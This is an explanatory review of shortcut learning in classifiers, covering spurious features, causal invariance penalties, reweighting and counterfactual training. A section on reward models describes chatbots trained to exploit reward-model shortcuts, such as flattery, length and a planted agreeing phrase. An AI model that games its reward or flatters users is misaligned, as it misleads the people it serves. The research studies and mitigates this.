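# Suppressing spurious features in classifiers with counterfactual interventions and adversarial training

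## What shortcut learning is

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to label new inputs, such as marking a chest X-ray as diseased or healthy, or an online comment as toxic or harmless. Shortcut learning occurs when the program learns a rule that works on its training examples but depends on something incidental to the task, so the rule fails when that incidental thing changes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the usual definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. The problem has several names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) treat spurious correlation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to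 do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated cues) as parts of one subject, and note that researchers who use one name rarely cite those who use another.

### The classifier and its features

Most of the classifiers at issue are neural networks with two parts. An encoder turns the input X into a vector of numbers h(x), the representation. A prediction head, often a single linear layer, turns that vector into the prediction f(x). Ordinary training adjusts both parts to make the average error over the n training examples as small as possible:

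minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier gives the true label a lower probability. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A feature matters only as far as it lowers the average loss, regardless of why it predicts the label.

The distinction between good and bad features therefore has to come from outside the data. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in training, but the analyst judges that it should not affect the prediction; the variable behind it is the nuisance attribute Z. A core feature has a relation to the label that the analyst expects to hold wherever the classifier is used. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The bird is the core feature and the background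 is the spurious one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a core feature more strictly, as one that takes the same value on two inputs exactly when their true labels agree. Most real tasks have no feature that predicts the label this perfectly.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped around it. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and it is correlated with pneumothorax in hospital archives because doctors insert it after making the diagnosis.

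In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined an existing network for reading chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the network's misses were pneumothoraces without a drain, then labelled the test set for drains. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure hides the weaker performance on cases without a drain, which matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is already under treatment. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) later found the same pattern, with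 AUCs of 0.81 overall, 0.85 with a drain and 0.77 without.

These gaps alone do not prove that the drain drives the score, because the cases with drains might be easier for some other reason. Kina and Petersen (2026) tested this more directly in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* by separating images where drain and disease were both present or both absent from images with only one of them. A standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on the first group and 0.226 on the second. If the network had only found cases with drains easier, its AUC would have stayed above 0.5 on the second group. Instead, it usually ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them. The test sets were small, with about 100 images, but the result held across ten training runs.

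### A worked example

A training set might have 1,000 images, each with a binary label Y and a binary nuisance attribute Z. For example, Y = 1 could mean pneumothorax and Z = 1 could mean that a drain is visible.

| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 475 | 25 |
| Y = 0 | 25 | 475 |

Y and Z match in 950 images, or 95%, so a rule that predicts Y from Z alone is right 95% of the time. A rule that instead uses a core feature, such as the edge of the collapsed lung, is right 90% of the time in every cell of the table.

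| Data | Share with Y = Z | Rule that reads Z | Rule that reads the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Inverted test set | 5% | 5% | 90% |

A balanced test set has no association between Y and Z, and an inverted test set reverses the association found in training. Ordinary training favors the rule that uses Z, because it makes 50 mistakes on the training set and the core rule makes 100. The Z rule would also score better on an ordinary held-out test set, which comes from the same source as the training data and has the same 95% match between Y and Z. Delzer and Bender name this as a main reason why shortcuts survive model selection.

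The accuracies in the table follow a general formula. If a classifier has accuracy a on images where Y and Z match and accuracy b where they do not, it scores ra + (1 − r)b on data with a share r of matches. At r = 0.95, the mismatched images carry only a twentieth of the weight. The formula also shows that a balanced test set alone is not enough to tell whether a classifier relies on Z. A classifier with a = 100% and b = 80% relies on Z, but it scores 90% on balanced data, the same as the core rule. Its reliance on Z shows on the inverted set, where its accuracy drops to 81%.

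Worst-group accuracy avoids the choice of r altogether. Sagawa and colleagues split the data into groups, one for each combination of Y and Z, and reported the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, z) of P(f(X) = y | Y = y, Z = z)

In the example, the core rule scores 90% on this measure and the rule that uses Z scores 0%, because it gets every mismatched image wrong. Real networks fall in between. On Waterbirds, where only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, an ordinarily trained network averaged 97.3% on test data and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and the nuisance attribute is gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had near-perfect training accuracy in every group, so they had fitted the rare cases without learning anything from them that generalised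 to the test data.

Worst-group accuracy is only as informative as the list of groups used to compute it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes tests in which the make-up of the minority group changes, for instance through a different mix of bird species. In these tests, one existing method lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy, although it had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data.

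### Why training favours the shortcut

In the worked example, the classifier relies on Z simply because Z is the better predictor. If the core feature's errors are unrelated to Z among images with the same label, the odds that Z is correct when the two features disagree are (0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.90/0.10), or about 2.1 to 1. The most accurate classifier for this training distribution, even with access to both features, therefore always predicts the label that Z indicates. More data from the same distribution would not change this.

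Networks take shortcuts even when the core feature predicts the label just as well or better. One explanation is that they tend to learn simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to tell the classes apart. They then shuffled only one half across images to see which half a trained network used. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference. In synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones.

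Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They gave the core feature a predictivity of 0.90 and the spurious one 0.85, then scaled up the spurious feature's signal in the input by a factor of 64. Networks relied on the spurious feature more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was small in linear models, appeared with a single nonlinear hidden layer, and grew with depth. Similarly, a standard vision network relied more on the object that covered more pixels in an image, which may help to explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts.

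Simplicity does not cover every case, though. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, produced shortcut learning in a linear model where both features were equally simple. With labels coded as +1 and −1, each input had the form

x = [B·z, y, noise]

The first coordinate is a spurious feature, multiplied by B = 10, that matches the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The second is the label itself, a perfect core feature. The remaining 298 coordinates are random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%.

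Their explanation uses the margin, y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. On data that a linear model can separate, cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so training never reaches a minimum. Instead, gradient descent drifts towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. Keeping the weights small favours the shortcut, because a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 1/B, here 0.1, on the enlarged spurious feature.

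The model can use noise to fit the remaining hundred or so training examples, where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Weights built from those examples' noise vectors raise their margins in proportion to the number of dimensions d, but disturb the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues proved that when the mismatched group is small, and d and B are large enough, combining the shortcut with memorised noise needs smaller weights than any classifier that relies more on the core feature. This can happen even with fewer parameters than training examples. It also fits the results on Waterbirds, where accuracy on the rare groups was near perfect in training but poor in testing.

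If margins cause shortcut learning, a loss that stops rewarding large ones should help. Puli and colleagues tried four such losses, and all of them improved worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks. On Waterbirds it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, replied that margins cannot be the only cause. They showed that in linear networks the shortcut can dominate the decision boundary even under very strong margin control, because common patterns in the training data get more weight than rare ones. The two results are compatible because they assume different data. Puli's core feature has no noise, so a linear model can give every example the same margin. It cannot do this on Lim's data, where points scatter around their group averages. Real images look more like Lim's data.

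In a 2026 paper, Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and found that they learned the colour first and the digit's shape later. The networks relied less on colour when trained with smaller batches, and more when the images contained random noise. Their theory, which assumes separate subnetworks for the two features, likewise predicts that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts.

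Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tied the outcome to the amount of data. They treat learning as compression: a rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions. With N examples the total is L + N·D, so a complex core rule overtakes a simple shortcut at

N = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

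The crossing exists only if the core rule predicts better than the shortcut on the training data, which it does not in the worked example. More data is not always safer, because past a further threshold the learner can learn complicated cues specific to one hospital or camera, and these also fail elsewhere.

The kind of feature and the architecture also matter. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few coarse, low-frequency cues in tasks where fine detail predicts the label best. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared Transformers, the architecture behind language models, with plain feed-forward networks on artificial features of graded difficulty. The Transformers handled noise better but had more trouble learning complex features that predicted the label well. The networks also differed greatly in size and training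 settings, so these results cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

### Three different aims

"Removing a shortcut" can mean three things, and success at one does not guarantee the others.

Suppressing Z can mean removing it from the representation, so that nobody can recover it from h(x). Erasing chest-tube information from a trained network is one attempt at this. Taken literally, this is a severe requirement, because even a prediction made without Z can reveal it. In the worked example, the core rule doesn't use Z, yet its prediction agrees with Z in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of training images because Y and Z are correlated. Anyone who sees the prediction can therefore guess Z fairly well. The prediction stops providing information about Z only among images with the same label.

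A weaker aim is for the classifier not to use Z, even if the encoder represents it. The encoder can register the drain as long as the prediction would be the same if the drain were absent. Counterfactual invariance formalizes this requirement.

The practical aim is a classifier that stays accurate when the data shift, which balanced and inverted test sets measure. A classifier can achieve this while still encoding and using Z. Kina and Petersen froze MedSigLIP, a pretrained medical image encoder, so it kept whatever it encoded about drains. They then adjusted the classifier's scores separately for images with and without drains. The AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on images with only a drain or only the disease, but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on the others. The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Applying it to their standard network brought both AUCs to 0.73, so that network's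 scores already contained diagnostic information that the effect of the drain had obscured.

Models can also differ internally in ways that accuracy does not show. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several remedies and found differences in how well they separated Z from the task that classification scores did not reveal. Claims of success therefore need to specify the aim. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) reported on two aims, reducing the classifier's use of Z and improving its accuracy. At a clinician's request, a coding agent built a pneumothorax classifier with balanced training data, gradient reversal (which trains the encoder to hide Z) and general regularisation. On use, the partial correlation between drains and the classifier's output fell from 0.53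 to 0.07. On accuracy, AUC on images without drains rose in all five test cohorts, in one of them from 0.701 to 0.898. Because the agent combined several measures, the result does not show how much each contributed.

One family of remedies changes the nuisance attribute Z, in the input or inside the network, and trains the classifier to keep its prediction the same. The other trains the encoder against an adversary that is trained to predict Z from the representation, until the adversary can no longer do so.

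## Which invariance the causal assumptions justify

Both families of remedies need a precise definition of what should stay the same when Z changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gave the definition that most later work uses. It also showed that the right training penalty depends on how the data were generated, particularly on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

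### Counterfactual invariance

Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for almost every input,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

In the chest X-ray case, X(z) and X(z′) are the same patient's image with and without the drain.

The definition compares two versions of the same input, but we only ever observe one. A tester can sometimes approximate the missing version by editing the input, for example by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review. Other attributes, such as the sentiment of a whole document, are much harder to edit. Veitch and colleagues therefore asked what pattern an invariant predictor would produce in ordinary data, which contains only one version of each example, along with its recorded value of Z.

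They split the input into parts according to their causal relations with Y and Z:

- W is the part that Z does not affect.
- B is the part that Z affects but that has no causal link to Y.
- M is the mixed part, with causal links to both.

No one has to specify which pixels or words belong to each part. The split matters because, at least when Z is discrete, a predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if it depends only on W.

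### Two directions of causation

In the causal direction, the input causes the label. For example, a model might predict how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z. Readers vote after reading the text, so the text causes the votes. Sentiment can also have a real influence on the votes through M, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review.

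In the anti-causal direction, the label causes the input. An example is predicting a reviewer's star rating from the text of a film review, with the film's genre as Z. The reviewer forms an opinion and then writes the text to explain it. If changing "Adam Sandler" (a comedy actor) to "Hugh Grant" (a romance actor) changes the predicted rating, the predictor is not invariant to genre.

Diagnosis from images is usually anti-causal, because the disease produces the abnormal findings. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) uses pneumonia on chest X-rays as its main example, with the patient's sex as Z. Predicting heart disease from environmental risk factors is causal, because the risk factors contribute to the disease.

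With text, it is often debatable whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives both cases: the writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have read the text and then chosen a label. Eisenstein argues that deciding which correlations are spurious always takes knowledge of the task, because almost every word is correlated with the label to some extent.

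### From the graph to a testable independence

Y and Z can be associated even if neither causes the other. One reason is confounding, where a common cause U affects both. For example, book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may be quicker to mark reviews as helpful, so product type would link sentiment to helpfulness. The other reason is selection, where an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Y and Z. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only if they are excellent, then genre and rating will be associated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among all films.

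Two rules determine which independence follows from a causal graph. A variable that causes two others, or lies between them in a causal chain, transmits association between them until the analyst holds it fixed. A common effect of two variables transmits association between them only when the analyst holds it, or one of its effects, fixed.

In the anti-causal graph, Y causes W, and every open path from W to Z runs through Y. Conditioning on Y blocks these paths, so W is independent of Z among examples with the same label. An invariant predictor depends only on W, so its predictions are also independent of Z given Y, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

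In the causal graph with confounding, Y is a common effect of W and either U or M, so it blocks the path between W and Z unless we condition on it. W is therefore marginally independent of Z, and an invariant prediction satisfies the same condition, f(X) ⊥ Z.

This result fails under selection. Entry into the dataset is an effect of Y, so looking only at the selected examples opens the path. Holding Y fixed closes it again, but only if Z has no real influence on the label through M. Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious when W and Z together contain all the information about Y that is in the input.

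| Causal structure | Extra condition | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | None | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
| Input causes label, confounding only | None | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Input causes label, selection only | Purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |

If the input causes the label and the data involve both confounding and selection, the theorem gives no independence to enforce.

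Chest drains fit this scheme only roughly. Doctors insert the drain because of the disease, so Y causes Z directly. That alone is harmless, because W and Z are still independent when Y is held fixed. But doctors are also more likely to drain a large collapse than a small one, so the size of the collapse is associated with the drain even among patients who all have a pneumothorax. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of dependence as the main limitation of their work. When something other than Y links W to Z, enforcing the independence discards useful information, here the size of the collapse. A working drain also re-expands the lung, which changes the core feature.

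### What invariance guarantees when the data shift

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and label frequencies, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or the selection rule. For example, a classifier might be trained on data with few book reviews and then used on data with many. By their Theorem 4.2, the invariant predictor with the lowest risk (expected loss) on the training distribution also has the lowest risk among invariant predictors on the new one, so the analyst can find it without data from the new setting.

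The theorem applies to squared error and cross-entropy, and it holds in three cases:

- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The input causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and W and the confounder make separate, additive contributions to Y.

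The proof for the anti-causal case uses Bayes' rule. The best invariant predictor is the expected label given W, which depends only on how often each label occurs and how W is distributed for each label. Neither changes between compatible distributions. The last case requires additivity because the confounder might otherwise change how W relates to the label, and no amount of training data would reveal the relation in the new setting. None of the theorem's three cases covers a change in how common the disease is.

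The guarantee compares invariant predictors only with each other, so a predictor that uses Z might still do better in every setting. Suppose Z is whether a patient has received a contrast dye, and a bright spot appears on a scan only if the patient has a tumour and has received the dye. Removing the dye removes the spot, so an invariant classifier has to ignore the spot. Yet the spot always means a tumour, whatever the association between tumours and dye, so a classifier that uses it does better in every setting. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to prove that the best invariant predictor does not always have the best worst-case performance.

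Theorem 4.4 shows that the two do coincide under a stricter version of the purely spurious condition. This version requires that the mixed part M add nothing about the label once W and Z are known, and that each value of Z occur with more than one label. Any gain from using Z then depends on the direction of the association, and some compatible distribution reverses that direction. In the 1,000-image example, the rule that uses Z scores five percentage points higher than the core rule on the training distribution and 85 points lower on the inverted one.

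### Why the choice of independence matters

Marginal and conditional independence can have very different downsides. In the 1,000-image example, the base rate (the share of images with Y = 1) is 95% in the group with Z = 1 and 5% in the group with Z = 0.

Marginal independence requires the classifier to predict Y = 1 equally often in both groups. Let q be that shared rate. In the group with Z = 1, at least |0.95 − q| of the predictions must be wrong, because the share of positive predictions differs from the share of positive labels by that much. In the group with Z = 0, at least |q − 0.05| must be wrong. These two bounds sum to at least 0.90, and since the groups are equally large, the overall error on the training population is at least 45%.

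This is a case of a general lower bound. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under marginal independence,

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates

Their subject is fairness, where Z is an attribute such as gender and marginal independence is called demographic parity. The bound holds for every algorithm and every representation. If a classifier only approximates marginal independence, the bound drops by the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. The core rule in the example predicts Y = 1 for 86% of images with Z = 1 and 14% of those with Z = 0, a gap of 0.72. The bound is then 0.18, just below the rule's actual total of 0.20.

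A perfect predictor and the core rule both satisfy conditional independence, although marginal independence rules them out. A perfect predictor always outputs Y, so among images with the same label its output is constant and carries no information about Z. The core rule satisfies conditional independence because it is right 90% of the time in every cell.

A penalty meant to stop a classifier from using Z can even encourage it to do so. A classifier that reads only the example's core feature can equalise predictions across the two groups only by ignoring that feature, which gives 50% error. A classifier that also reads Z can reduce the error to about 46% by making fewer positive predictions on images with Z = 1 and more on images with Z = 0.

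Zhao and Gordon measured the loss of accuracy on census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. As they put more weight on hiding gender from an adversary, the gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 0.189 to 0.028, but the summed error of the two groups rose from 0.275 to 0.360. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses alternatives based on equal error rates, which allow a perfect predictor even when base rates differ.

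### Turning the independence into a penalty

To enforce an independence, training needs a measure of how far the predictions are from satisfying it. Veitch and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions by looking for the function whose average differs most between them. The search covers a family of smooth functions defined by a kernel k, which scores how similar two values are. The squared MMD then has a simple form:

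MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are predictions from one group, and b and b′ are predictions from the other. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, similarity within groups equals similarity between them and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the result is zero only when the distributions match.

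The marginal penalty is the MMD between predictions for Z = 0 and predictions for Z = 1. The conditional penalty computes this MMD separately for each label and sums the results. Training minimises cross-entropy plus the penalty weighted by λ. Another way to encourage conditional independence is to train against an adversary that receives the label as well as the representation.

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with each penalty at many strengths. Their first test used Amazon clothing reviews, with the star rating (high or low) as Y. They drew a random binary Z and marked it in the text by adding one of two suffixes to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when Z = 1. They then selected reviews so that Y and Z matched in 30% of the training data. They could produce the exact counterfactual of every review by swapping the suffixes.

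Swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, which matches this anti-causal data, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only at very low accuracy. This is because the base rates here are 30% and 70%, so by the lower bound, exact marginal independence would mean an error of at least 20%.

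The second test used a more natural attribute, the sentiment of the review, with the star rating as a proxy. Y was whether readers found the review helpful in the causal task, and whether the product was tagged "Clothing" in the anti-causal task. The team approximated counterfactuals by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive, possibly because the network learned to use sentiment to even out the groups, as in the worked example.

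The same pattern appeared when the association between sentiment and label changed. Y and Z matched in 30% of the training data, and the team raised this share in the test sets. The unpenalised networks lost accuracy quickly, and on the causal task they did worse than chance once the share reached 80%. The matching penalty gave the best worst-case accuracy in each task but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set.

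The third test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. The annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the data are anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the network gave every pair the same label, which satisfies any independence condition but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

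These results support the theory's main prediction, that the penalty has to match the causal structure. But they come from a single language model, and swapping adjectives is a crude way to change a review's sentiment.

### Reweighting before penalising

The lower bound depends on the base rates, so it disappears if the base rates are equal. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, therefore reweight the training data before they apply the marginal penalty. Each example with label y and attribute z gets the weight

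u(y, z) = P(y)·P(z) / P(y, z)

In the 1,000-image example, the 950 images where Y and Z match each get a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and the 50 mismatched images each get 0.25/0.025 = 10. Each cell of the table then has a total weight of 250, so Y and Z are no longer associated. In the reweighted data, the core rule predicts Y = 1 half the time in both groups, so it satisfies marginal independence without losing accuracy.

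Makar and colleagues combine reweighting with the penalty because each has a weakness alone. If Y and Z are associated and the penalty is unweighted, the best invariant predictor has a penalty above zero, and reducing it further lowers accuracy. Reweighting alone would remove the shortcut with unlimited data, but it makes training noisy because a few examples carry much of the weight. In the example, the 50 mismatched images carry half of the weight, and the 1,000 images are worth only about 190 equally weighted ones by the standard formula (Σu)²/Σu². The penalty reduces this noise by ruling out predictors that depend on Z. The method also needs examples of every combination of Y and Z, since a missing combination has no images to reweight.

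They tested the method on pneumonia detection in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as Z. They sampled the training data so that 90% of one sex had pneumonia and 90% of the other did not. The table shows average AUC over five runs, on test data with the same association and on test data with none.

| Training method | Same association | No association |
|---|---|---|
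| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty, no reweighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best when the association disappeared and lost almost nothing when it stayed. The ordinary network's results varied a lot between runs (standard error above 0.06), so its exact scores are unreliable.

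The conditional penalty also matches the causal graph, but it did worse than the theory would suggest. Makar and colleagues suspect that it is hard to estimate in small batches, because each batch must be split by label as well as by Z. In the worked example, a batch of 64 images would contain on average fewer than two from each rare cell, too few to compare distributions. Veitch and colleagues trained with batches of 1,024. The best penalty in theory may therefore not be the best in practice when some combinations of label and Z are very rare.

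### Independence does not guarantee invariance

An invariant predictor must satisfy the independence, but the penalties rely on the converse, that a predictor which satisfies the independence will be close to invariant. Veitch and colleagues acknowledged that this does not follow. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often a prediction changes when Z changes.

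In one of their examples, Z and U are two coin flips, and the output is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half the time whatever Z is, so it is independent of Z. But changing Z with U fixed always changes the output.

Negation in language has this structure. Eisenstein uses a toy model of restaurant reviews in which each sentence combines a plain or negated verb ("was" or "wasn't") with a positive or negative adjective. If all four combinations are equally common, the verb alone does not predict the sentiment of the sentence, but negating the verb always reverses the sentiment.

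Fawkes and Evans also found that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are those that use no input affected by Z. If Z affects every input, only a constant prediction is invariant. This is a smaller problem when Z is a drain that covers a few pixels than when Z is the sentiment of a review, which may influence every word.

The objection is logically correct, but it matters less for some aims than for others. If the aim is stable accuracy when the data shift, conditional independence alone is enough in the anti-causal case, as Makar and D'Amour proved. A classifier's risk is the average of its risks in the four combinations of label and Z, weighted by how common each combination is. Conditional independence makes the risk the same for Z = 0 and Z = 1 within each label. Changing how often Z occurs with each label then only moves weight between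 combinations with equal risk, which leaves the total unchanged. Individual predictions may still depend on Z, as long as the changes cancel out. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for training on data from several sources, uses a similar argument.

*DISCO* (2025) proves that, in a standard anti-causal model, conditional independence makes the indirect and spurious counterfactual effects on the prediction zero. But these effects are averages over many cases, so individual predictions can still change when the effects are zero.

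Accuracy limits how many individual predictions can change when a drain is added or removed, whereas independence does not. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of diseased patients with a drain and 90% of those without, and the two groups are otherwise comparable. Adding or removing the drain can change the prediction only for patients whom the classifier gets wrong in one of the two versions, which is at most 10% + 10% = 20% of them. The formula that Fawkes and Evans derive for binary outputs gives the same limit. At 50% accuracy the limit rises to 100%, as with the coin flips. High accuracy in every group is therefore evidence of approximate invariance, but a low penalty value alone is not.

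If each individual prediction should ignore Z, the most direct check is to change Z and see whether the prediction changes, as Veitch and colleagues did with their suffixes. Training on such counterfactual pairs enforces counterfactual invariance itself, rather than an independence condition that does not guarantee it, provided that someone can produce realistic pairs.

### Penalties for reward models

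Since 2025, researchers have applied these penalties to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. If annotators tend to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model can learn to reward length or flattery itself.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added an MMD penalty to this training. For an attribute with many values, such as length, they sort responses into bins and add up the MMD between every pair of bins. The marginal version compares all responses at once, while the conditional version compares preferred responses only with each other and rejected responses only with each other.

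In one test, researchers created a shortcut by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then used each reward model to train a chatbot based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and sampled 50 responses to every test question. With the ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses for 92.67% of questions. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%, averaged over three runs.

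Wang and colleagues derived the marginal penalty from a graph in which the response causes the preference. In this test, however, they placed the phrase according to which response was preferred, so the label caused that part of the text. The conditional penalty is the right one for such data, which may explain its large advantage.

Their other results are less consistent. In a sentiment task on film reviews, where the shortcut was a topic such as music or acting, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but lowered average accuracy on reviews without the topic from about 74% to 61%. The marginal penalty raised that accuracy to 88% but reduced the bias less. On shoe reviews, the conditional penalty gave better accuracy, and the marginal penalty brought little or no gain. In a test of discrimination by gender, race and age, the marginal penalty had the lowest average score (0.058), compared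 with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model.

An independent comparison found much smaller benefits. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the shortcut in the test data and recorded the lowest accuracy. The penalty raised it from 0.47 to 0.54 in a similar flattery test, and from 0.31 to 0.34 in a test with shoe reviews, which is still worse than guessing. Ng and colleagues were testing their own competing method, which reached 0.63 and 0.60, and they used a small network on top of BERT instead of a large language model. Even so, their results suggest that the penalty's success depends heavily on the setting.

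*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a different method for the same goal. Its reward model's average score hardly varied with response length on mathematics problems (standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups). The ordinary reward models in that comparison gave clearly higher scores to shorter answers, so length bias does not always favour long ones.

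*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the idea to the chatbot's own training, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details. Its method equalises the expected reward across the two prompts in a pair when the details should make no difference. The team identified these cases by labelling, for every pair, whether the details change what a correct response requires, following a policy they developed with domain experts. For example, a patient's age may be irrelevant to a question about billing but essential to one about dosage.

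## Training on counterfactual examples

An independence penalty compares whole groups of examples, so it can miss changes in individual predictions that cancel out. Training on counterfactual examples works on single inputs instead. Someone changes one attribute of an input, and the classifier trains on both versions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose what to change: the nuisance attribute Z or the core feature.
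2. Produce the changed input x̃ by hand, with a fixed rule or with a generative model.
3. Decide the label ỹ of the changed input. The label stays the same if only Z changed, and flips if the core feature changed enough to alter the right answer.
4. Add x̃ to the training data with the label ỹ, or penalise the difference between the predictions for x and x̃.

### Two losses and two kinds of pair

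Adding the changed inputs to the data gives counterfactually augmented data. The loss is the ordinary one with an extra term:

L = (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ·ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ)]

The weight λ sets how much the changed inputs count. The alternative is a pair-consistency loss, which compares the two predictions with each other:

L = (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ·d(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ))]

Here d measures how far apart the two predictions are, for example by their squared difference. This loss suits only pairs whose label stays the same, because it pushes the predictions together. The second term needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled inputs. It is zero when the classifier is counterfactually invariant on these pairs. A constant prediction also makes it zero, as with an independence penalty, so the first term is needed to keep the classifier accurate.

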